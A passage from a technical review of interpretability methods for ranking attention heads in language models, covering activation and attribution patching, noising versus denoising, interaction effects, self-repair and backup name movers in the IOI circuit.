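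Screening heads by attention avoids most of the computation in a sweep, but it can discard important heads before they are tested. *HydraHead* points out that a head may attend strongly to the right token and be overridden by later components, or attend diffusely and still carry the information the model needs. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models sequences such as AAABAAA to complete, and found many heads with an easily interpreted attention pattern in which they attended to the symbol that appeared only once. Removing the heads that best fitted this pattern did less damage than removing random heads, whereas removing heads in order of their estimated patching effect lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than random removal.

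#### Signed and absolute rankings

A signed ranking puts L10H7 at the bottom, below more than a hundred heads that do almost nothing, while an absolute ranking puts it near the top. Pinier and colleagues ranked by signed effect because they wanted the heads that help the model answer correctly. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) ranked the connections between components by absolute score because they wanted a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, including the parts that lower its score.

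An absolute ranking also depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take the absolute value on each prompt and then average. A head with an effect of +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half therefore scores 0.3, but would score 0 if they averaged first. Their rule finds heads whose role changes from prompt to prompt, but it also gives every noisy head a positive score, because absolute values cannot cancel. Reporting the signed mean next to the absolute one lets readers distinguish these cases.

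### Changing the corrupted prompt

Zhang and Nanda's 2023 tests remain the standard reference for how much the corruption method affects which heads a sweep finds. In their main IOI experiment, they corrupted only S2. They either used the John and Mary swap, which produces another normal IOI sentence, or added Gaussian noise to S2's vector, with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors.

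The table gives the number of heads in each class that passed their two-standard-deviation rule. They counted two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, fewer than in Wang and colleagues' full lists.

| Class | Token swap, probability | Noise, probability | Token swap, logit difference | Noise, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Duplicate token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
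| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Negative name mover | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The two corruption methods gave different results on every score Zhang and Nanda tried, though the difference was smaller for logit difference than for probability. Every detected head belongs to the published circuit, so the sweep produced no false positives, but it missed important heads. No condition found more than one of the three name movers, which write the answer into the prediction.

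#### What noise does to the name movers

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise, besides removing information, might stop later heads from working normally because it produces vectors that the model never received in training. To test this, they measured how the name-mover heads divided their attention. On clean prompts, these heads gave the indirect object 0.58 of their attention on average. After a token swap, the pattern was the same with the two names exchanged, as expected if the mechanism was working normally on a different sentence. After noise, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the first mention of the subject.

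Patching the S-inhibition heads' clean values into the token-swap run recovered the whole logit difference (R = 1.04) and nearly restored the name movers' attention. Patching them into the noised run recovered about half of the logit difference (R = 0.49), and the attention pattern stayed abnormal.

Noise also made one head that normally helps with the task, L0H10, look harmful on two of the three scores. L0H10 is a duplicate token head, and its usual attention from S2 to S1 had largely disappeared. It is in the first layer, where it reads the noisy vector directly.

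Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. The attention measurements show that noise disrupts the name movers but do not prove that this disruption explains the differences in the table. Even so, the result for L0H10 is a good reason to prefer token swaps, because it links a wrong entry in a ranking to a head that noise had disabled. Noise is still an option when no replacement has the same number of tokens.

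#### Which token to change

The choice of which tokens to corrupt affected the results more than the corruption method did. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and the indirect object instead of S2, they found all three name movers with almost every combination of method and score.

Their explanation is that each corruption traces different information. Replacing S2 changes which of the two earlier names is the answer but leaves those names in place. Replacing S1 and the indirect object changes the names but keeps the answer in the same position, so the experiment finds the heads that process the names themselves.

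The IOI circuit suggests why this would reorder the heads. The S-inhibition heads mainly determine which position the name movers avoid. When S2 changes, restoring one S-inhibition head redirects several name movers at once, so it can have a larger effect than restoring any single name mover. This also raises the two-standard-deviation cut-off. When only the names change, the position to avoid is the same in both runs, so restoring the S-inhibition heads has less effect and the name movers stand out.

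This probably explains Munigety's ranking too, because the clean and corrupted prompts in that experiment had the same word order and differed only in the pair of names. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, even though one ranked all three name movers at the top and the other missed most of them. Nanda also suggests swapping the two names in the first clause, which would reveal heads that track the position of the indirect object. Swapping S2 leaves those heads partly hidden.

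A ranking of IOI heads applies to one kind of prompt pair. Running the sweep with two or three kinds of corruption takes more compute, but comparing the rankings side by side shows which heads rank high only because of the chosen contrast.

### Estimating the sweep with gradients

Attribution patching replaces the patched runs of a sweep with an estimate. The gradient of the score with respect to a head's output gives the rate at which the score would change if that output changed slightly. Multiplying this rate by the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs estimates the effect of the full patch:

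```
δ            = z_clean − z_corrupt
estimated Δ  = δ · ∂s/∂z                 gradient taken in the corrupted run
estimated R  = estimated Δ / (s_clean − s_corrupt)
```

According to Nanda, patching each head separately at each position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt would take about 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four. Nanda admits that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because an experimenter could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch only the important heads at each position separately.

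The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly as the head's output moves from its corrupted value to its clean one. But transformers contain many nonlinear functions, especially the softmax that sets attention weights. Suppose that patching a head changes how a later head divides its attention between two names. Before the patch, the later head's attention score for the right name is 4 lower than its score for the wrong name, so the right name gets 1.8% of the attention. The patch raises the right name's relative score by 8, which increases its share to 98.2%. The true change is 0.96, but the softmax curve is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient estimate is only 0.14, about a seventh of the true value.

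Underestimating a head's effect is worse than overestimating it. Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidates and then running activation patching on the top ones. This second step catches heads with inflated scores, but it misses important heads that the gradient ranked too low to be tested.

#### How good is the estimate?

Pinier and colleagues compared the two methods across all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. Their variant patched in each head's average clean output and scored the probability of the right answer. The Pearson correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the heads, was 0.60. The top-20 lists overlapped by 95%, the top-50 by 90% and the top-150 by 91%.

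These figures are compatible because a few heads have large effects and most have effects near zero. The large effects dominate the Pearson correlation. The Spearman correlation gives equal weight to every rank, so it falls when thousands of nearly irrelevant heads change places. From tests on one model, Pinier and colleagues conclude that attribution patching is good enough for selecting the strongest heads but that the complete rankings are not interchangeable.

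A 95% overlap in the top 20 still means one wrong head in 20, and that head can be important. Zhang and Wang found such a case in GPT-2 small on 50 IOI prompts. L4H11 had the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174, which is 4.4 times too low, and ranked it 27th. Any circuit built from the estimated top 20 would have left it out. (Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate token head, while Wang and colleagues list it as a previous token head.)

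Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way later parts of the network respond to the patch, as in the attention example above. They therefore add a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes:

```
corrected Δ = δ · ∂s/∂z + ½ δᵀ H δ       H = matrix of second derivatives of s with respect to z
```

Adding the second-order term would raise the estimate in the attention example from 0.14 to 0.69, much closer to the true 0.96. For L4H11, it raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Computing the term takes one extra backward pass per head but doesn't require constructing the full matrix H. Because each head needs its own pass, Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only suspicious estimates. They flag a head when the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate exceeds 0.3, and for L4H11 the ratio was 1.32.

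They also tested a version that splits the patch into several small steps and corrects each one. On the Greater-Than task, in which the model must complete a year with a later one, five steps raised the overlap with GPT-2 small's true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. The gain was smaller for the top 20, where overlap rose from 49.1% to 53.8%, so nearly half of the selected heads still did not belong there.

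The correction can also increase the error. On the IOI task in Pythia-410M, the one-step version raised the average error on the top five heads from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. The patch moved the heads' outputs so far that a curve fitted at the starting point overshot. Taking five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

#### More prompts do not remove the bias

Averaging over more prompts reduces random errors, but attribution patching also consistently overestimates the influence of some heads and underestimates that of others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, where four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Averaging over 10,000 prompts would give a precise but wrong value for such a component.

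Recurring errors are predictable, so the paper's method corrects for them. It runs real patches on a small set of calibration prompts, computes each head's average error there, and adds it to that head's average estimate on all the other prompts. For factual questions in two Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. Using the calibration measurements alone as the final answer was 6 to 15 times worse than using them as corrections. The method saves computation only with a few thousand prompts or more, so it is of little use for a typical IOI experiment. For GPT-2 small, it is easier to run the full sweep.

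### Would new prompts give the same order?

Even a sweep with real patches covers only a sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the exact effects of edges (connections between components) vary between prompts in GPT-2 small on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. They did not measure whole heads. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. For gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

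If heads vary as much as these edges do, the standard error of a head's mean recovery over 100 prompts is about 5% of its value. Two heads with mean recoveries of 0.30 and 0.32 would each have a standard error of about 0.015, so their order could easily reverse on a new sample. A head at 0.10 would stay below both. The leading heads usually differ by enough to keep their ranks, but the order in the middle of the list depends heavily on the sample.

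*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ablated each of a model's 144 heads on a copying task and found that their ranking was very stable between one set of prompts and a new set, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974. On the new prompts, ablating the top five heads had a mean effect of 0.412 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of log probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads.

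A stable ranking can still contain the wrong heads for the task. Four of these five heads were in the first two layers, where ablation may disrupt almost anything the model does. The study therefore subtracted the damage to an unrelated arithmetic task. The remaining effect was 0.139 nats, within the range for random heads (−0.130 to 0.163). The same heads would probably rank highest in a new sample, but their rank may reflect general damage rather than a role in copying.

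Méloux and colleagues found much less stability in circuits chosen from gradient estimates. They drew 100 new datasets with replacement from the original prompts and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8, or about 89% shared, over at least 100 resamples.

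The gap between 0.974 and 0.561 comes partly from what each study compared. The ablation study used exact effects and the whole ranking, where swapping two neighbours has very little effect. Méloux and colleagues used estimates and a hard cut-off, so a small change in score can move an edge in or out of the circuit. Some of their circuits also contained only a handful of edges, and replacing one edge in a circuit of six lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.71. Their threshold of 0.8 is therefore very strict for a short list of heads, and any study that applies it to one should state the list's length.

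Part of the instability comes from the estimation method. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared a standard gradient method with their own version, which follows each activation more closely as the input changes from corrupted to clean. The circuits from their version overlapped between samples at least as much as those from the standard method, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

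#### New wording

The evidence on rephrased prompts is mixed. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates activated different circuits. On a subject-verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges.

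Differences between the studies could explain this. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb agreement task and compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, so averaging could not hide differences between templates. Munigety found that L9H9's recovery barely changed when the IOI prompts had a different form, falling from 1.02 to 0.96. The strongest head's recovery can therefore stay nearly the same after rewording, even if much of the circuit changes.

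When a prompt set mixes templates, a head that is essential in one template and has no effect in three others gets a middling average score. Its rank then depends on the mix of templates. Ranking the heads within each template first would show this without any more patching runs, because the sweep has already produced a score for every head on every prompt.

### Reporting ties and uncertain ranks

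A simple way to check a finished sweep is to split the prompts into two halves, compute each head's mean effect in each half, and correlate the two sets of values. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) calls the effects reliable if the Spearman correlation is at least 0.6, attenuated if it is between 0.3 and 0.6, and unresolvable if it is below 0.3. These cut-offs are conventions, and they are conservative because each mean uses only half the prompts. The usual correction for this, which the paper does not apply, would raise a correlation of 0.6 to 0.75 for the full set. If the effects are unresolvable, a weak correlation between them and another property of the heads is not evidence that the two are unrelated.

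One correlation for the whole list does not identify which ranks are uncertain. A bootstrap does, and it needs no new model runs:

```
repeat 2,000 times:
    draw n prompt pairs with replacement
    for each head h:
        R[h] = (sum of h's changes) / (sum of gaps)      over the drawn pairs
    rank the heads by R
for each head, report:
    mean R, a 95% interval for R, a 95% interval for its rank,
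    and the share of draws in which it reached the top k
```

In each bootstrap round, every head must be scored on the same drawn pairs. Some pairs raise or lower recovery for many heads at once, and using the same pairs keeps this shared variation from obscuring differences between heads. If the prompts come from a few templates, the bootstrap should resample the templates as well.

An entry might give a head's recovery and its interval along with "L9H6, rank 3 (2 to 5), in the top five in 96% of draws." Two heads whose order reverses in a third of the draws are effectively tied, and a paper should describe them as tied rather than base an argument on their order. If the cut-off for the top k falls between them, the fairest options are to keep both or to repeat the later analysis with each.

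Exact ties can come from rounding. Many large models run in bfloat16, a number format with about eight binary digits of precision, which rounds logits between 16 and 32 to multiples of 0.125. With a gap of 6 logits, one prompt's R moves in steps of about 0.02, twice the threshold that *HydraHead* uses. Many weak heads will have exactly the same score on a given prompt, and software may sort them by layer number or at random. Running the sweep in 32-bit precision removes most of these ties. Heads that are still tied should each get the average of their ranks, so two heads tied for fourth and fifth would both get 4.5.

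Testing every head also produces false positives. At the usual 5% significance level, a sweep of 144 heads with no real effects would yield about seven significant results. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to some of its tests. This procedure adjusts the significance threshold to limit the expected share of false positives among the selected results, but it does not correct the effect sizes. The top-ranked head's recovery tends to be inflated on the prompts used for the ranking, so the final figures for selected heads should come from different prompts.

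## What causal effect does a head's recovery capture, and which heads does it miss?

A precise, stable ranking can still omit heads that the model depends on. In a denoising sweep, a head scores well only if its clean output is useful while most other activations are still corrupted. A noising sweep measures a different causal effect and can produce a very different ranking.

### AND and OR structures

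In one of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, a component C reads from A and B, and only C affects the output directly. If C needs both A and B, denoising either one alone recovers nothing, but noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both.

If C needs only one of A and B, the results reverse. Denoising finds both, but noising A alone has no effect because B still supplies the input C needs. C has an effect in every test.

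A transformer has an AND structure when a later head depends on an earlier one, and it has an OR structure when several heads can do the same job. The IOI circuit has something like both, because the duplicate token heads' signal has little effect unless the S-inhibition heads pass it on, and several heads can copy the indirect object's name.

#### Why a late head can restore the behaviour alone

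When heads depend on one another in a chain, denoising favours those at the end of the chain. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random words.

Noising shows that the behaviour depends on both the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean value brings back the whole behaviour even though the head's output is still corrupted, because that value already reflects the head's clean output.

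A set of components that restores the behaviour is therefore a cross-section of the circuit, which carries the necessary information towards the output but need not include the components that produced it. Path patching can recover the missing steps. In the Nobel example, denoising has to restore only two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. Keeping the behaviour intact while noising everything else also requires leaving the connection from the head to the neuron clean.

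### Four outputs and three effects

Vaidvanathan and colleagues express the difference between the two directions as a formula. In their notation, patching in both directions gives four scores:

```
Y(a)            clean run
Y(a')           corrupted run
Y(a', M(a))     corrupted run with the head's clean output     (denoising)
Y(a, M(a'))     clean run with the head's corrupted output     (noising)
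```

These four scores define a total effect and three parts that add up to it:

```
TE  = Y(a) − Y(a')                                   total effect
PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')                            pure indirect effect
PDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')                            pure direct effect
INT = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')       interaction

TE  = PIE + PDE + INT
```

In mediation analysis, "indirect" means through the head and "direct" means around it. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the change from making only the head's input clean while the paths around it stay corrupted. The pure direct effect (PDE) is the change from making everything except the head clean. The interaction (INT) is the rest of the total effect, which appears only when the head and the paths around it are both clean.

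The total effect is also the gap in the formula for normalized recovery, so a head's recovery under denoising is its pure indirect effect as a fraction of the total:

```
R               = PIE / TE
noising effect  = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = PIE + INT
noising / gap   = (PIE + INT) / TE = R + INT / TE
```

If recovery is calculated as a ratio of means, every head has the same denominator, so ranking heads by recovery gives the same order as ranking them by mean pure indirect effect (PIE). Patching in the two directions gives the same effect for a head only when its interaction is zero.

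Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE), following a convention in epidemiology. Judea Pearl, who introduced the term in 2001, defined it with the rest of the system in its baseline state, which is what they call PIE. Readers comparing papers therefore need to check the formula, because "NIE" can refer to either quantity.

The AND and OR examples are extreme cases of interaction. In the table, A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the patch replaces A.

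| Output | PIE | PDE | INT | Total effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

### Why interaction is the normal case

Information from the prompt can reach the answer without passing through a given attention head, because the residual stream also carries everything from earlier layers and from the other heads in the same layer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this other content the head's bypass. In a denoising run, the head contributes clean information, the bypass contributes corrupted information, and later layers receive the sum.

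If the later layers were affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant, the effects of the head and the bypass would add up and INT would be zero. But the later layers contain softmax functions, normalisation and MLPs, which are not affine. For example, suppose the later computation squares the sum of the head's output and the bypass, each of which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The clean score is 4, the corrupted score is 0 and both patched scores are 1. PIE and PDE are therefore 1 each, and INT is 2, half of the total effect.

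The general formula is:

```
INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

δ_M = change in the head's output between the two prompts
δ_B = change in the bypass between the two prompts
H̄   = second derivatives of the score, averaged over the region
      between the four runs
```

INT is small when the prompts are so similar that the head and the bypass barely change. INT depends on the product of the two changes, so halving both divides it by four if the curvature stays the same, while any linear effect only halves. INT is also small when the later layers are nearly affine in the region between the runs, even if the prompts are very different.

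Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked the formula on six IOI heads by moving each head's patched output gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The interaction was negative for the name mover L9H9 and positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6.

They also tested 129 small transformers that a tool called Tracr compiled from hand-written programs. Researchers use such models to test circuit-finding methods because they know the right answer in advance. Tracr keeps each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so patches seldom interact. In 99 of the models, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. A method that works on compiled models may therefore fail on trained ones, where interaction is common.

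### How far the two rankings agree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran exact patches in both directions on every attention head and compared the two rankings.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
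| Greater-Than | The starting year changes | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names replace all the names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Unrelated names replace all the names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year changes | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the most informative because only the corrupted prompt differs between them. Replacing the names with unrelated ones lowered the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509, as expected if larger changes produce more interaction.

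In 2020, Vig and colleagues found that the two directions gave similar effects for attention heads, and assumed no interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the similarity to prompts that differed by a single pronoun. But with a correlation of 0.603 on a gender-bias task, the heads can still rank quite differently in the two directions.

The lowest correlations may make the problem look worse than it is, because they also reflect changes in rank among the many heads with effects close to zero. Checking whether the directions give different results for important heads requires looking at the heads one by one.

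### Which IOI heads each direction misses

For GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted version. The clearest disagreement concerns L9H9:

```
PIE             = +2.575 logits     rank 1 of 144 under denoising
INT             = −2.281 logits
noising effect  = 2.575 − 2.281 = +0.294 logits     rank 12 under noising
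```

If the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is about 3.6 logits, close to the model's usual clean score on this task, then L9H9 has a normalized recovery of about 0.72, but corrupting it in the clean run removes only about 8% of the gap. The first result suggests that this one head accounts for most of the model's performance on the task, while the second suggests that the model would perform almost as well without it.

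The rank of L9H6, another name mover, changes even more. It has the second-highest PIE, at +1.085, but ranks 142nd by noising effect, third from the bottom. Its noising effect is −0.473, so corrupting it slightly improves the model's answers.

The next table gives the ranks of all 26 heads in the published circuit. Both rankings are signed.

| Class | Heads | Ranks under denoising | Ranks under noising |
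|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | L9H9, L9H6, L10H0 | 1, 2, 3 | 12, 142, 10 |
| Backup, similar to a name mover | L10H10, L10H6, L10H1, L9H0 | 4, 5, 6, 12 | 20, 15, 21, 128 |
| Other backup | L9H7, L10H2, L11H9, L11H2 | 9, 11, 16, 142 | 11, 29, 33, 141 |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | 10, 8, 133, 7 | 6, 3, 1, 4 |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | 139, 129, 63 | 14, 16, 5 |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | 19, 59, 32, 52 | 2, 22, 9, 8 |
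| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | 123, 62 | 26, 7 |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | 144, 143 | 144, 143 |

Noising ranks the name-copying heads too low. All four backup heads that resemble name movers rank lower under noising than under denoising, and L9H0 drops from 12th to 128th. Denoising misses the early part of the circuit. Noising places all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, but denoising places only L5H5 there. Similarly, L8H6 has the largest noising effect of any head but a PIE of almost exactly zero.

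Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition have none to detect. The choice of names probably matters too. If neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in the corrupted prompt, the name movers cannot copy either one, whichever position the S-inhibition heads steer their attention away from. This would also explain why restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference in Zhang and Nanda's experiment, where the corrupted prompt still contained both names.

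The top 26 heads under denoising include 14 of the circuit's heads, and the top 26 under noising include 19. Together, the two lists include 23. The three missing heads are L11H2 and the two negative name movers, which are strongly harmful in both directions. The combined list also includes up to 19 heads from outside the circuit, so an experimenter would need further tests to tell which heads belong to the circuit.

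The comparison slightly favours noising. Wang and colleagues found the circuit largely by disabling heads in clean runs, so it is unsurprising that noising finds more of it. The figures are also averages over very different prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across pairs is larger than its mean, and a head with almost no average effect may still matter on particular prompts.

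Noising and denoising can rank heads similarly even when the list of heads is incomplete. When the corrupted prompts only swap the names, the two rankings nearly match, but noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26 because the clean and corrupted prompts both contain a repeated name.

### Backup heads and self-repair

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment that had revealed the backup name movers. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

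Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text by comparing two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the right next token. If no later component responded to the loss of the head, that logit would fall by the same amount. Self-repair is the difference:

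```
self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)
```

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single heads with outputs from unrelated text. On the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, they found repair for many late-layer heads across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families.

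#### How the model compensates

Some of the repair comes from the model's final normalisation and involves no other head or neuron. Before computing its logits, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head whose output aligns with those of the other components usually shortens this vector, so the division leaves the remaining evidence for the right token larger than before. In one head of Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when Rushing and Nanda patched in unrelated outputs, and on all of them when they set the head's output to zero.

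By one estimate, normalisation repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The figure is rough because direct effects close to zero made many of the individual ratios extreme, and each ratio had to be capped between 0% and 100%. It is still a reason to avoid zero ablation, or to hold the normalisation factor fixed when studying repair.

In another mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, a component normally counteracts the head. Suppose that a head adds 1 to the logit of the right token, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama-7B, the top compensating neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different texts.

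The negative name movers probably contribute to L9H9's large negative interaction in the same way. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that L10H7 has a noising effect of −1.25 in the intact model but +0.27 after they ablate the three name movers. Corrupting a name mover in a clean run may therefore remove some of the negative name movers' suppression along with the name mover's own contribution. In the corrupted run, "Mary" is not in the prompt, so a negative name mover has no earlier copy of the name to attend to and suppress.

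#### How much of the effect disappears

Repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) that repair offsets about 70% of an effect, and note that the remaining 30% of a large effect is still easy to detect. But Rushing and Nanda found that repair for single heads varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so that the model did better without the head.

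Rushing and Nanda expect noising to find most of the important heads despite repair, because a few heads have much larger effects than the rest. They expect mistakes mainly near the cut-off, but warn that repair may be complete on some narrow tasks. The error can be serious, as with L9H6, which ranks 142nd on the IOI task.

Self-repair can arise without training having selected for it. Normalisation compensates for missing heads as a side effect of its arithmetic. Rushing and Nanda also suggest, more speculatively, that each layer may reduce the error remaining in the current prediction. On this view, if an earlier head leaves an error uncorrected, the error is still detectable in the residual stream and a later head can reduce it.

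#### Negative interaction does not identify a backup

If a head takes over when the name movers fail, ablating the name movers should increase that head's noising effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this for all eight backup heads. The noising effects of three of the four heads that resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) hardly changed, although all three have negative INT. L10H2 has an INT close to zero, but its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2's noising effect changed most, from −0.36 to +0.24.

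Neither direction of single-head patching can reliably find heads that behave like L11H2. Noising such a head leaves the name movers in place, so the head does not take over their role. Denoising it copies in its output from the clean run, where it did not perform that role either.

### Searching for backups after removing the main heads

Gong and colleagues propose testing heads in the state where backups are active. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a set `S` of primary heads that the experimenter already knows. It measures every other head `u` twice, once with `S` in place and once with `S` removed:

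```
effect with S present:   e(u)     = logits(intact model) − logits(without u)
effect with S removed:   e(u | S) = logits(without S) − logits(without S and u)

score(u) = size of e(u | S) − size of e(u)
```

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts. This measure ignores any change that raises all logits equally, and it doesn't require specifying a correct answer. A backup head scores high because its effect grows when the primary heads are missing, while a head whose effect is the same size with or without them scores zero.

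Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can be insufficient to distinguish a backup head from a useless one. They construct a backup head that has no effect on the output as long as the primary heads work. Its activation, gradient and ablation effect are identical to those of a useless head, so any score based only on these quantities is the same for both.

In a test on the IOI task, the three name movers were removed and the other 141 heads were ranked. The method separated the eight documented backups from the rest with a ROC-AUC of 0.941. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. The best score from the intact model, a corrected form of attribution patching, reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers, without subtracting the importance each head already had, reached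 0.758, so the subtraction improved the ranking.

Because so few of the 141 heads are backups, a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still contain errors near the top. Average precision, which is more sensitive to those errors, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the same attribution method.

Several checks support the result. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked 16 that closely matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, so damaging the model is not enough to expose the backups. They also removed the name movers while holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups and 0.27 when they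 held eight random heads. The method may therefore find compensating heads that the original labels omit.

However, the comparison with the labels is partly circular. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their effects after disabling the name movers, so a method that also disables the name movers has an advantage. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. In 11 of 12 new test cases, the scores correlated positively with an independent measure of repair, but the mean correlation was only 0.123.

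Conditional co-ablation is fast enough to run routinely. Scoring 141 candidates takes 284 runs per prompt, and the full calculation over 48 prompts took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU. Its main limitation is that the experimenter must supply the primary heads. The three name movers were the top three heads under denoising, so a denoising sweep would have identified the right set here, but a noising sweep would not have.

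### Unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

*Conditional Co-Ablation* compares two states of the model. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, examine many more. They selected ten heads from the IOI circuit and tested all 1,024 combinations of active and mean-ablated heads. For each head, they calculated how much the logit difference rose when the head became active, given each of the 512 possible states of the other nine. Three of these gains define the split:

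```
lowest   = smallest gain in any state of the other heads
alone    = gain when the other nine heads are all ablated
highest  = largest gain in any state of the other heads

unique       = lowest
redundant    = alone − lowest
synergistic  = highest − alone
```

The redundant part is how much other heads can reduce a head's usefulness, and the synergistic part is how much they can increase it. The three parts add up to the highest gain.

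| Head | Class | Gain alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

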